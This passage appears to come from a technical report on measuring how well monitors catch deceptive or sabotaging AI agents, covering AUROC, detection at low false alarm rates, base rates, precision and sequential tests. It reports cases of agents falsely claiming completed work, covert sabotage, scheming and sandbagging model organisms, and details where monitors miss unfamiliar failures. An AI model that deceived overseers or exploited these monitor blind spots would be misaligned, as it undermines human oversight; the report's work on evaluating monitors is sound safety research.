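AUROC equals the average detection rate across all false alarm rates from 0% to 100%. The company can only use false alarm rates up to about 0.1%, and that range contributes at most 0.1 percentage points to the average. A monitor that detected no positives in that range could still have an AUROC of 99.9%.

Two monitors with the same AUROC can have very different detection rates at a low false alarm rate. For example, a monitor that scores half the positives above every benign transcript, and the other half no differently from benign transcripts, has an AUROC of 0.75. So does a monitor whose scores for positives and benign transcripts follow bell curves of equal width, with the average positive 0.95 standard deviations higher. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the first catches 50% of positives and the second less than 2%.

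Subtracting AUROC from 1 gives the average share of benign transcripts that score above a real positive. With an AUROC of 98.7% and a million transcripts a day, about 13,000 benign transcripts would on average be ahead of each real positive in the review queue, and the staff can read only 1,000. A few badly missed positives can dominate this average, so a typical positive may rank much higher, but AUROC alone isn't enough to tell.

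### AgentDecept: an AUROC of 0.979 and a detection rate of 19%

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) had agents carry out everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and music applications, with added pressure such as an order from an apparent authority or a corrupted file. A language-model judge then compared each agent's report with the record of what the agent had seen and done, and did not have to establish intent to deceive. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its query quota, deleted no emails, and reported that it had deleted all the eligible threads.

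To test probes, the researchers replayed the transcripts through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and scored each trajectory by its highest token score. The activations therefore came from a model reading the transcripts, not from the agent that wrote them. The AUROC was 0.979 on 37 Gemini trajectories with an explicit false claim and 295 without one.

The table adds exact binomial confidence intervals to their results. The last column gives the detection rate a developer would expect from the AUROC alone, assuming two bell curves of equal width.

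| False alarm rate per turn | Caught | Detection rate | 95% interval | Expected from AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 of 37 | 18.9% | 8% to 35% | 71% |
| 2% | 21 of 37 | 56.8% | 39% to 73% | 79% |
| 5% | 37 of 37 | 100% | 91% to 100% | 89% |

Most of the deceptive trajectories scored just below the 1% threshold, in a narrow band. Allowing one more false alarm per hundred turns tripled the detection rate, so a small calibration error would also change it greatly. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per turn, the probe could have caught at most the same seven trajectories. For a broader target that included concealment and evasive wording, the AUROC was 0.943 and the detection rates were 17.9%, 35.9% and 74.4%.

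Zhang and colleagues measured false alarms per turn but detection per trajectory, and the trajectories in the benchmark averaged 16 turns. A false alarm rate of 1% per turn could therefore mean anything from 1% to 16% per trajectory. The AUROC narrows this range. If a threshold flags a share f of harmless trajectories and catches a share d of the deceptive ones, then

AUROC ≤ 1 − f · (1 − d)

because the ROC curve can't rise above d to the left of f, or above 1 to the right. With an AUROC of 0.979 and a detection rate of 18.9%, f is less than 3%, provided that the researchers computed the AUROC on whole trajectories, as their counts suggest. The low detection rate is then a real weakness at strict thresholds and not mainly a product of the mixed units.

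Another probe had a lower AUROC but caught far more positives at a 1% false positive rate. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduces the probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues on role-played deception. The reproduction had an AUROC of 0.963 and a detection rate of 86.7% when the threshold was set to flag 1% of 1,000 answers to everyday instructions. The comparison is rough, because everyday answers are easier to tell from role-played lies than honest role-play would be. The 86.7% may also be unreliable if the reproduction shares the threshold error that Cooney and colleagues found in the original code.

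### Detection at fixed false alarm rates

A developer comparing monitors needs each one's detection rate at the same few false alarm rates, such as 0.1%, 1% and 5%, along with the numbers of positive and benign cases used. A ROC curve on linear axes is little help because all false alarm rates below 1% fall in the leftmost hundredth of the plot. If the false alarm axis is logarithmic, the range from 0.01% to 0.1% is as wide as the range from 10% to 100%.

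A logarithmic vertical axis is useful too, because it separates a monitor that catches 5% of positives from one that catches 0.5%. That difference matters if one confirmed case of sabotage would make the company investigate the model. The curve should stop at the lowest false alarm rate the data can measure. With 295 benign trajectories, one false alarm is a rate of 0.34%, so the test can't measure detection at a false alarm rate of 0.1%.

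### Sabotage by agents

Hollinsworth and colleagues report detection rates at fixed false alarm rates for SHADE-Arena, the sabotage scenarios on which their best probe had an AUROC of 98.7%. The detection rate is the share of steps, from the first act of sabotage onwards, that the probe flags. On the largest Qwen agent, the best probe, EFC, flagged 73.0% of these steps at a 1% false alarm rate, 83.3% at 2% and 93.6% at 5%. EFC uses the average activations across many tokens and six layers, and how those activations vary together.

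The results for another agent, Kimi K3, show how quickly detection falls as AUROC declines:

| Probe | AUROC | Flagged at 1% | Flagged at 2% | Flagged at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six linear probes | 0.89 | 16.4% | 25.7% | 45.2% |
| Average of six small neural networks | 0.94 | 30.5% | 41.7% | 60.5% |
| Small transformer | 0.98 | 61.2% | 72.7% | 85.6% |
| EFC | 0.98 | 64.5% | 75.5% | 89.2% |

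The ranking of probes can change from one agent to the next. On the largest Nemotron agent, the linear probes flagged 45.6% of sabotage steps at a 1% false alarm rate, while EFC flagged only 29.1%, although the AUROCs of all four probe types were within 0.05 of one another.

The clearest case comes from BashArena, a second benchmark, in which agents have extensive control over a computer system. Claude Haiku 5.5, which read the transcript as text, and EFC scored the same steps by the largest Qwen agent. Their AUROCs were nearly equal, at 0.976 for Haiku and 0.980 for EFC, but at a 1% false alarm rate Haiku flagged 35% of the sabotage steps and EFC flagged 73%. A third monitor, GPT-6.1 Sol, had an AUROC of 0.937 but could not reach a 1% false alarm rate. So many honest steps either received its maximum score or had their requests blocked by its provider that even the highest possible threshold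 flagged more than 1% of them.

These detection rates are probably optimistic for a deployment, because Hollinsworth and colleagues set each threshold on benign steps from the same scenarios in which they measured detection. The company won't have benign steps from the scenario in which its agent commits sabotage, and a threshold set on other work may flag far more or fewer than 1% of steps there. Sampling error is a minor concern, since there were more than 13,000 benign steps for each of the largest agents.

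The researchers also had to leave out cases they could not label step by step. They used 14 of the 26 SHADE-Arena scenarios and dropped any attack in which the judge saw no clear act of sabotage. For Kimi K3, this removed 20 of 274 successful attacks, all in a scenario about allocating money to charities. The exclusions make the labels cleaner but may remove the subtlest sabotage.

The wording of the follow-up question also depended on the benchmark. For BashArena, the researchers asked about "a hidden side task" because a more general question produced false positives in long episodes. A company would not know in advance to ask about this. The researchers warn in their conclusion that false positives may be a challenge in realistic deployments.

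### Failures that a monitor has never seen

Real sabotage may be unlike anything in the monitor's training data. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested how well monitors catch unfamiliar failures. They trained their own guard models, which are language models fine-tuned to classify conversations as safe or unsafe, and kept seven kinds of failure out of the training data. They then set the threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations and measured the share of each kind of failure that the guard model caught.

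| Kind of failure | Caught at a 1% false alarm rate |
|---|---|
| Unsafe replies like those in training | 90.8% |
| Attempts to control the user | 82.7% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% |
| Scheming | 37.1% |
| Concealed use of tools | 2.8% |
| Lies about missing or failed tools | 0.6% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% |

Feng and colleagues report average detection rates of 33.7%, 38.8% and 44.1% at false alarm rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%. The 38.8% includes the familiar failures in the first row. For the seven unfamiliar kinds alone, the average is 31.3%.

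Quadrupling the false alarm rate raised the average detection rate by only about ten percentage points, whereas in AgentDecept doubling it tripled detection. Lowering a threshold helps a lot when many positives score just below it, but much less when the monitor doesn't respond to the failure. A developer can't tell from the detection rate on familiar failures which situation applies.

Adding an anomaly detector based on the Mahalanobis distance raised the average detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate from 38.8% to 44.8%, but it caught only 2.7% of the lies about missing or failed tools. It also flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations machine-translated into Swahili. Including 20 Swahili examples in the detector's reference data reduced that to 7.6%.

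### Different kinds of deception and different styles

Probes also detect some kinds of deception much better than others. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* tested a standard probe on ten datasets with one model, Gemma 2 9B. Its AUROC was 0.984 on a game in which the model had to convince others of something false, but 0.374, worse than guessing, on a set of lies told under pressure. Probes trained on labelled examples from the test dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations contained information that the standard probe did not use.

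The researchers then trained probes on pairs of prompts about specific kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment or white lies. The best single probe raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.721. Picking the best specialised probe for each dataset raised it to 0.797, but that choice relied on labelled test cases. The probe that did best on half of a dataset was also the best on the other half only 45% of the time.

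A developer that doesn't know which kind of deception to expect could run all 16 specialised probes together, but each would add false alarms. To keep the total false alarm rate at or below 0.1%, it could allow each probe a rate of 0.00625%. If benign scores follow a normal distribution, each threshold then rises from 3.09 to 3.84 standard deviations above the benign mean. Suppose one kind of lie averages 4 on the same scale on its matching probe, with the same spread as benign scores. That probe would catch 82% of those lies at the lower threshold and 57% at the higher one. The actual loss in detection would be smaller because many of the probes' scores are strongly correlated. The developer can measure it by putting the 16 scores on a common scale and calibrating on the highest score for each benign transcript.

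*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) tested probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. The probes had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on clean data, but their performance fell sharply when the style of the text changed. Training on varied styles brought the average AUROC back up to between 0.979 and 0.983 on styles absent from the training data.

The recovery suggests that the problem was narrow training data, not probes in general. But the AgentDecept probe had the same AUROC, 0.979, when it caught 19% of false claims at a 1% false alarm rate. Before relying on a probe trained this way, a developer should rewrite the same lies and honest answers in several new styles, keep the threshold fixed, and measure both error rates in each style.

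### Counting organisms instead of transcripts

A model organism can produce thousands of lies in an afternoon, but they all come from one training run and usually concern one secret. If a monitor catches the first hundred, it will probably catch the next hundred. For n lies divided equally among organisms, with m from each, the effective sample size is

n / [1 + (m − 1) · r]

where r is the correlation between the results for two lies by the same organism. With three organisms, 300 lies each and a correlation of 0.5, the 900 lies are worth about six independent ones. More lies from the same three organisms would barely increase that number.

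Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probe on eight organisms. At a 2% false alarm rate, it caught between 5% and 94% of the lies, depending on the organism, with an average of 40%. If each organism counts as one observation, the 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about 17% to 62%. If a developer instead assumed 300 independent lies per organism, the interval would be 38% to 42%, which is far too narrow for predicting the result on a new organism.

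Perfect results on a few organisms are weak evidence too. If a monitor catches a share d of all organisms, the chance that it catches all K in an independent sample is dᴷ. If it does catch all K, the 95% lower confidence bound on d is 0.05^(1/K).

| Organisms tested, all caught | 95% lower bound on the detection rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 7 | 65% |
| 13 | 79% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

In a 2026 audit, Anthropic caught all three overt saboteurs. On its own, that result is compatible with a method that would miss more than 60% of such models. The right K can also be debatable. AISI's 13 organisms cover only seven types of behaviour, so if a monitor caught all 13, a cautious developer would use the bound for K = 7.

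All these bounds assume that real cases come from the same population as the model organisms. Testing 59 overt saboteurs would not bound the detection rate for models that hide their sabotage, because those models come from a different population.

### Leaving out one family at a time

To estimate how well a monitor detects an unfamiliar kind of deception, a developer can group the positives into families, train the monitor on all but one family, and test it on the one left out. Repeating this for every family gives a detection rate for each kind of deception when it is left out of training. The developer needs to set a new threshold on benign cases in each round, because retraining changes the scores. Splitting the transcripts at random instead would put near-copies of the same lie in both the training and test data.

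In an experiment reported on Anthropic's alignment research blog, researchers got open models to lie in 12 settings and then fine-tuned the same models to classify whether they had lied. Fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie used in training. When the researchers trained on half the types and tested on the rest, the AUROC was only about 0.70 to 0.75.

Feng and colleagues also left out one kind of failure at a time. For their smallest Gemma guard model, adding the other six kinds to the training data raised detection of scheming from 14% to 70% and of concealed tool use from 0% to 23%, but detection of insecure code only from 0% to 0.3%. Some gains may come from overlap between similar test sets, so they also trained a separate guard model on each of the other kinds and counted the failures that at least one of these models caught. The separate models caught 36%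 of scheming cases, compared with 70% for the model trained on all six kinds, so combined training did help there. For flattery, the separate models caught 50% and the combined model 43%.

The average detection rate over the families left out is a fair forecast only if the next real case is equally likely to resemble any of them. A more cautious developer can use the lowest rate among those families. If the real family is like one more random draw from the same collection as the K tested families, the chance that its detection rate is lower than all of theirs is at most 1 / (K + 1). This bound is 12.5% with seven families and 5% with 19.

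The cautious figure is often too low to be useful. For the larger guard model in the table above, the weakest family is insecure code, with a detection rate of 0.0%. Among the eight organisms, the weakest is the one that underperforms at mathematics, at 5%. That organism's labels are disputed, so its 5% may not reflect a weak monitor. But a developer who removes a family only after seeing its low score will overestimate detection. The developer has to check the labels before seeing the scores, and apply the same check to families on which the monitor does well.

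### Assuming how different real cases could be

Instead of treating the stand-ins as representative, a developer can assume a limit on how unrepresentative they are. Suppose no kind of positive is more than G times as common among real cases as in the test set. The share of positives missed can then be at most G times as high, so

detection rate in use ≥ 1 − G · (1 − detection rate in the test)

If the monitor catches 95% of test cases, its detection rate on real positives is guaranteed to be at least 85% when G is 3 and 50% when G is 10, but there is no guarantee when G is 20. Sampling uncertainty weakens the bound. Catching 37 out of 37 test cases gives a 95% lower confidence bound of 92%, so with G at 3 the guarantee falls to 77%, even if the 37 cases are independent.

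The calculation fails if the test set has no examples of some kind of real case, because no finite G then exists. The developer can instead assume that a share u of real cases is of unknown kinds and that the monitor misses them all. The detection rate is then at least (1 − u) times the test result. If u is 40% and the test result is 95%, the detection rate is at least 57%.

A developer can also subtract a fixed amount from every stand-in's score and count how many remain above the threshold. In the earlier bell-curve example, prompted lies averaged 6 and the threshold was 4.06, so a drop of 1.94 would cut detection from 97% to 50%. A drop of this size is quite plausible, since the trained organisms averaged 4, which is 2 points lower than the prompted lies. The developer can't learn the true G, u or drop in score from any of these calculations, but can use them to state how different real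 cases would have to be before the monitor stopped being useful.

### Training on a handful of real positives

If the company ever confirms a few real cases, it will have to decide whether to use them for training or testing. Tyagi and Heimersheim's results suggest that even a handful can be worth training on. But they measured the gain in average AUROC, and that gain could come from any part of the ROC curve, so we can't tell from it how many more positives a probe would catch at a 0.1% false alarm rate.

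With four confirmed cases, the developer can use every case for both training and testing by training four probes, each on three cases, and testing each probe on the case left out. If all four probes catch their test case, the 95% lower bound on the detection rate is about 47%, assuming the four results are independent. The final probe, trained on all four cases, may do slightly better.

If two of the cases come from the same incident, the developer needs to leave both out together, or the probe will have trained on a near-copy of its test case. If all four come from one incident, no independent case is left to test on, and the company still doesn't know whether the probe would catch a different kind of sabotage. If the company's existing monitor flagged the cases, they are all cases that this monitor could catch, so a high detection rate on them is weak evidence about the cases it missed.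 Cases found through user complaints, security logs or random checks are more valuable for testing, even if there are only two or three.

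## Precision when real cases are rare and the base rate is unknown

A monitor's precision is the probability that a transcript it flags for review is a real positive. It depends on the detection rate, the false alarm rate, and the base rate. Nobody knows the real base rate, so the calculation starts from the ten per million assumed in the invented deployment.

### Bayes' rule in counts

Suppose a day's traffic contains P positives and B benign transcripts. A monitor with detection rate d and false alarm rate f flags d·P of the positives and f·B of the benign transcripts, so

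precision = d·P / (d·P + f·B)

Dividing everything by the total number of transcripts gives Bayes' rule, where π is the base rate:

precision = π·d / [π·d + (1 − π)·f]

The next table applies it to three invented thresholds for the company's monitor.

| False alarm rate | Detection rate | Positives flagged a day | Benign transcripts flagged a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
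| 0.1% | 70% | 7 | 1,000 | 0.7% |
| 0.01% | 40% | 4 | 100 | 3.8% |

Even at the strictest threshold, reviewers would read 25 harmless transcripts for every real positive. A better detection rate would barely improve precision. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, catching all ten positives would raise precision only from 0.7% to 1%, because the 1,000 false alarms would remain.

### Prior odds times likelihood ratio

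Bayes' rule is easier to use with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after an alarm = odds before × (d / f)

The ratio d / f is the likelihood ratio of an alarm, which is 90, 700 and 4,000 at the three thresholds. Before any alarm, the odds that a transcript is positive are 1 to 99,999. An alarm raises those odds to about 1 to 1,100, 1 to 140 or 1 to 25, depending on the threshold. For an even chance that an alarm is correct, the company would need a likelihood ratio of about 100,000. A monitor could reach that by catching half the positives with five false alarms per million transcripts.

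Some published detectors fall far short of that. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, tested language models as judges of whether a reply contained a hidden intention, such as covert advertising or emotional manipulation. When the judges did not know which kind of intention to look for, OpenAI's o3 caught 48% of the manipulative replies and flagged 3% of the others, a likelihood ratio of 16. Claude Opus 4 caught 98% but flagged 66% of the others, a ratio of 1.5. The newer GPT-5.4 had a ratio of about 7. These judges read text rather than activations. The manipulation was also deliberately overt, so subtler cases would probably be harder to detect.

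Half the replies in that test were manipulative, which made precision look much better than it would be in use. When GPT-4.1 was told to look for excessive caution, it had 82% precision and a 99% detection rate. If only 5% of replies had been positive, the same error rates would have given a precision of 19%.

A developer can rank monitors by precision without knowing the base rate, because it affects them all equally. *HALLMARK* (2026) makes this point about language models that check for fabricated citations. At a base rate of 2%, GPT-5.1 had a precision of 4.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 9.3%, although Gemini caught fewer fabrications. Gemini would have the higher precision at any base rate. The ranking is not enough to choose a monitor, since a very strict one could have excellent precision and catch almost nothing.

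The ratio d / f is an average over all scores above the threshold, and the likelihood ratios of individual scores can differ a lot from it. In the earlier bell-curve example, where hard negatives made up 5% of benign traffic, the alarm at a threshold of 4.06 has a likelihood ratio of about 480. The ratio is only 160 for a score of exactly 4.06 and about 8,000 for a score of 6. With ten positives per million transcripts, a transcript scoring 4.06 has a 0.16% chance of being real, and one scoring 6 has a 7.5% chance. Both figures depend on the assumed curve for positives, which the company has no data to estimate.

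### Intrusion detection and the polygraph

Computer security researchers have long faced the same problem. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) describes a hypothetical small network that produces a million audit records a day and has two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records. The base rate is 20 per million, twice the company's. With perfect detection and a false alarm rate of one in 100,000, two-thirds of alarms would be real. Lowering the detection rate to 70% would reduce that share only to 58%. But with a false alarm rate of one in 1,000, precision would be about 2% even with perfect detection.

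Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor in intrusion detection, and doubted that any detector could reduce it to one in 100,000 while still catching at least half of the intrusions. He also expected security staff to learn to ignore alarms when precision was low, even if there were few enough alarms to investigate. He assumed his base rate and called for measurements to replace it.

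He also noted that the absence of an alarm looks reassuring however good or bad the detector is. At the company's middle threshold, 99.9997% of the transcripts that raise no alarm are benign, but so are 99.999% of all transcripts.

Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to monitors for AI agents in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*. They expect scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, to be rare, and argue that the false alarm rate therefore determines whether a monitor is usable. Yet the low-false-alarm region they highlight on their ROC curves extends to a rate of 20%, which would give the company 200,000 false alarms a day.

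The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) worked through a closer analogy, screening government employees for spies. It assumed 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and a polygraph with an AUROC of 0.90, a higher accuracy than it thought the evidence supported. The table lists its figures and adds the precision and likelihood ratio.

| | Threshold set to catch most spies | Threshold set to limit false alarms |
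|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 of 9,990 | 39 of 9,990 |
| Precision | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Likelihood ratio of a failed test | 5 | 51 |

The stricter threshold classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but passing everyone without a test would classify 99.9% correctly. The National Research Council concluded that the polygraph offered an unacceptable choice between falsely judging too many loyal employees deceptive and missing too many threats. Spies are a hundred times as common in this example as positives are in the company's traffic.

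The council also had trouble finding real positives to test on. The 57 studies it used to quantify accuracy all concerned specific incidents, mostly mock crimes in which lying had few consequences. The council judged that their results almost certainly overstated accuracy in the field, and that accuracy in screening would be even lower.

Doctors sometimes screen for rare conditions with imperfect tests, usually because they can follow a positive result with a more accurate test. The council found no such follow-up for the polygraph, and advised agencies that used it to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate. The company's staff can follow up by reading the flagged transcript, so a precision of 0.7% is tolerable for a review queue, but not for automatically punishing a user or shutting down an agent.

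### Estimating the base rate from the flags

A developer might hope to work backwards from the number of alarms to the base rate. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed how to do this for diseases. The share of cases flagged, q, is made up of detected positives and false alarms:

q = π·d + (1 − π)·f

Solving for the base rate gives

π = (q − f) / (d − f)

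If the company's monitor flags 1,007 transcripts in a million, with f exactly 0.1% and d exactly 70%, the formula correctly estimates ten positives per million. But the estimate depends on subtracting 1,000 expected false alarms from 1,007 flags, so a small error in the false alarm rate causes a large error in the result. If f were actually 0.101%, the estimate would be off by 14 positives per million, more than the true number. Chance also makes the daily count vary by about 32, which shifts the estimate by about 45.

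Suppose the developer runs the monitor on 10,000 benign transcripts and it flags 100 of them. The estimated false alarm rate is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.8% to 1.2%. If the monitor then flags 1.2% of real traffic, every flag could be a false alarm. With a detection rate of 90%, base rates below roughly 0.2% therefore can't be distinguished from zero. A base rate of 0.2% would mean 2,000 positives a day, far more than the ten the company actually has.

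A larger benign set would help, but the developer would need about 80 million benign transcripts to reduce the standard error of f to half of the seven-per-million excess at the middle threshold. These transcripts would also have to be free of hidden positives. If the developer measures f on ordinary unlabelled traffic, any flagged positives count as false alarms, so f comes out equal to q and the formula gives a base rate of zero however many positives there are.

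A similar problem arises when the formula is used in medicine, even with much higher base rates. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) had a positive rapid HIV test. The corrected estimate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four-fifths of the variance came from the false alarm rate, which was estimated from a validation sample of only 32 people without HIV.

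The error rates measured on the validation sample must also hold in the population. In a Stanford survey of coronavirus infection in Santa Clara County, 1.5% of participants tested positive. The researchers' 95% interval for the true rate was 0.7% to 1.8%. A reanalysis, *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study* (2020), widened it to 0.3% to 2.4%, mainly by allowing the test's error rates to vary between laboratories. Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, warn that estimates for rare diseases can be highly sensitive to uncertainty in these error rates. A monitor's error rates can also vary between customers and model versions.

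When the observed share of flags is lower than the measured false alarm rate, the formula gives a negative base rate, which analysts usually replace with zero. In *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* (2020), Flor, Weiß and colleagues found in simulations that the traditional confidence intervals also contained the true value much less often than they should. They recommend a Bayesian method, which can't give a negative estimate. But they simulated base rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and their method starts by treating all of these as equally likely. If the company used it with a false alarm rate measured on 10,000 transcripts, the average estimate would be around 900 positives per million, because the data could not rule out rates much higher than the true one.

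The formula can't produce a useful estimate when the monitor flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated judge for a food-ordering agent that reported no faults in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23, and the corrected estimate was zero or less. The formula works better when the quantity being estimated is far from zero, as a model's accuracy usually is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses it to correct a language-model judge's estimate of another model's accuracy.

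The correction can also work if a first filter makes positives common. In *Counting the Uncounted*, Rafe and Das (2026) estimated how many of 5,018,079 Texas police crash reports mentioned a pregnant person. A keyword search picked out 6,840 reports, and a language-based classifier confirmed 5,333 of them. They applied the correction only within those 6,840 and separately checked a random tenth of the reports the search had not picked out. Concealed sabotage is harder to filter this way because it has no equivalent of the obvious words that nearly always appear in a report about a pregnant driver.

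The company can estimate the base rate better by reading what the monitor flags. If its staff confirm 49 positives among a week's 7 million transcripts, and those confirmations are correct, the base rate is at least seven per million. Dividing that figure by the monitor's detection rate gives an estimate that includes the positives it missed, so uncertainty about the detection rate makes this estimate uncertain too. A detection rate of 90% would imply a base rate of about eight per million, and one of 20% would imply 35.

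Finding no positives is harder to interpret, because the limit this puts on the base rate depends on the monitor's detection rate. If the staff read every flagged transcript for a week and confirm no positives, the 95% upper bound on the rate of caught positives is about 0.43 per million. With a detection rate of 70%, the base rate would be at most 0.6 per million. With a detection rate of 2%, similar to the rate for the larger Llama model's spontaneous lies, it could be as high as 21 per million. To find kinds of deception that the monitor never scores highly, the staff would have to read a random sample of unflagged transcripts.

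### Precision over a range of base rates

Since the company can't pin down the base rate, it should report precision for several plausible values. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, recommend stating the assumed base rate alongside precision for defences against deepfake fraud. For the three thresholds above, the result is:

| Positives per million | Precision at 1% false alarms, 90% detection | Precision at 0.1%, 70% | Precision at 0.01%, 40% |
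|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009% | 0.07% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 0.09% | 0.7% | 3.8% |
| 100 | 0.9% | 6.5% | 29% |
| 1,000 | 8.3% | 41% | 80% |
| 10,000 | 48% | 88% | 98% |

The strictest threshold has a precision of 3.8% in the hypothetical deployment. Its precision would be 98% on a test set with 1% positives, an imbalance that might seem realistic.

*Fusion Under Component Failure* (Singh, Verma and colleagues, 2026) has a similar table for detectors of AI-generated faces. A single detector and an ensemble each classified 94.7% of a balanced test set correctly, with precisions of 99% and 94% respectively. At a base rate of 0.1%, those precisions would fall to 11.4% and 1.4%. The ensemble's would be lower because it had more than nine times as many false alarms. The single detector's 11.4% is uncertain because it is based on only seven false alarms on 1,000 real photographs. The 95% interval for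 that false alarm rate is 0.28% to 1.44%, which corresponds to a precision between 6% and 24%.

When precision is low, it is roughly π·d / f, so uncertainties in the three rates multiply. Suppose the company knows that the false-positive rate f is 0.1%, but can say only that the base rate π is between 1 and 100 per million and the detection rate d is between 20% and 80%. Precision could then be anywhere from 0.02% to 7.4%. The highest value is about 370 times the lowest, which reporting only the midpoint would hide.

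Calculating the base rate needed for a given precision can be more useful. For one alarm in ten to be real, the base rate would have to be about 1,200 positives per million at the loosest threshold, 160 at the middle one and 28 at the strictest. Whether one in ten is good enough depends on the consequences of misses and false alarms, but the company can at least ask its engineers whether 160 per million is believable.

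### When one model version has most of the positives

A base rate of ten per million may not produce ten positives every day, because deception that training produces may appear in one version of a model and not in the next. Suppose nine in ten versions never deceive anyone and the tenth does so in 100 transcripts per million. The average across versions is still ten per million, which gives a precision of 0.7% at the middle threshold. But the actual precision at that threshold is 6.5% for the deceptive version and zero for the others.

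Clustering makes each confirmed case more informative. Before anyone has confirmed a positive, a flag from a new version has about a 0.7% chance of being real. Under these assumptions, one confirmed case shows that the version is bad, and the chance for the next flag rises to 6.5%.

The total number of flags may also reveal a bad version. In a week, the company's seven million transcripts produce about 7,000 false alarms at the middle threshold. The bad version adds 700 positives, of which the monitor catches 490. If transcripts are independent, the weekly number of false alarms has a standard deviation of about 84, so the 490 extra flags put the total nearly six standard deviations above normal. This is clear evidence of a problem if the company knows the false alarm rate exactly.

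The evidence is doubtful if the true false alarm rate may be 5% higher than estimated. At that rate, 0.105%, a clean version would produce 7,350 flags a week. The observed 7,490 would be only 140 more, about 1.6 times the usual variation. If the error can't exceed 5%, waiting helps, because after four weeks at the same rate the excess would be 560 flags, more than three times the usual variation. But if the estimate could be 7% too low, no amount of waiting would distinguish deception from a miscalibrated threshold.

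A new model version can easily cause a 7% error by shifting the benign scores. If those scores follow a bell curve and the threshold flags 0.1% of them, raising their average by 0.02 standard deviations produces 7% more flags.

Reading the flags would usually answer the question faster than counting them. In the bad version, 6.5% of flags are real, so a random sample of 100 would contain at least one real positive 99.9% of the time. Counting is most useful when individual cases look harmless to a reader, or when staff can't read enough of the queue.

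### Tests for evidence that builds up over time

If the company checks the count every week, false signals build up just as false alarms do over an agent's steps. If each weekly check has a 5% chance of a false signal, a clean version has a 93% chance of producing at least one in a year. Sequential tests avoid this by accounting for repeated checks from the start.

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is a standard method from industrial quality control. Let x(t) be the number of flags on day t and k a reference value between the normal count and the count that would cause concern. The company updates a running total each day:

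C(t) = the larger of 0 and C(t−1) + x(t) − k

The company investigates when the running total C passes a limit h. If a clean version averages 1,000 flags a day and the bad one 1,070, the company might choose k = 1,035 and h = 100. The total then usually falls back to zero on a clean version and rises by about 35 a day on the bad one. By a standard approximation, the test would detect the bad version after about four days on average and raise a false signal roughly once in 15 years.

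Those figures again assume that the false alarm rate is known exactly. If the true rate were 5% higher, a clean version would average 1,050 flags a day and set off the test within about a week. The company could guard against this by raising k to 1,060 and h to about 330, but the test would then take about a month to detect the bad version.

In a betting test, the tester starts with imaginary wealth of 1 and bets each day against the hypothesis that nothing is wrong. If the hypothesis is true, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so wealth is not expected to grow. If it is false, well-chosen bets make wealth grow quickly, as *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains. The tester raises an alarm when wealth reaches 1/α. If nothing is wrong, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most α, by Ville's inequality. *Efficient Online LLM Watermark Detection via Rao-Blackwellized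 E-Processes* (2026) relies on this property to check for a watermark continuously as text arrives, without increasing the chance of a false alarm.

For the company, a natural bet multiplies wealth each day by the likelihood ratio of the count under the two versions. If daily counts follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent rare events, that factor is

1.07ˣ · e⁻⁷⁰

A day with 1,000 flags cuts wealth to about a tenth, a day with 1,035 barely changes it, and a day with 1,070 multiplies it by 11. Two days of 1,070 flags would take wealth past 100, which is enough to raise an alarm at α = 1%. The logarithm of wealth is a running sum, so the betting test resembles a CUSUM that never resets to zero.

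Betting tests can also allow for a false alarm rate that the company knows only within limits, provided the bet is fair or unfavourable at every rate within those limits. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) proves that, for any valid monitor in a broad class of such problems, there is a betting monitor that raises its first alarm no later. The uncertainty still delays the alarm. If a clean version might average up to 1,050 flags a day, the best bet against that limit grows by about 21% a day on the bad version, so reaching 100 would take about 25 days instead of two.

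The tester must also choose what to bet on. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) warns that a badly chosen alternative can leave a test powerless to detect a real problem. If the company bet on 1,500 flags a day, a single day with 1,070 would wipe out almost all its wealth, even though 1,070 is itself a sign of the bad version. Splitting the initial wealth equally among ten bets on increases of different sizes is safer. If one of them is close to the truth, splitting reduces the wealth by at most a factor of ten compared with making that bet alone, which adds about one day to the test in this example.

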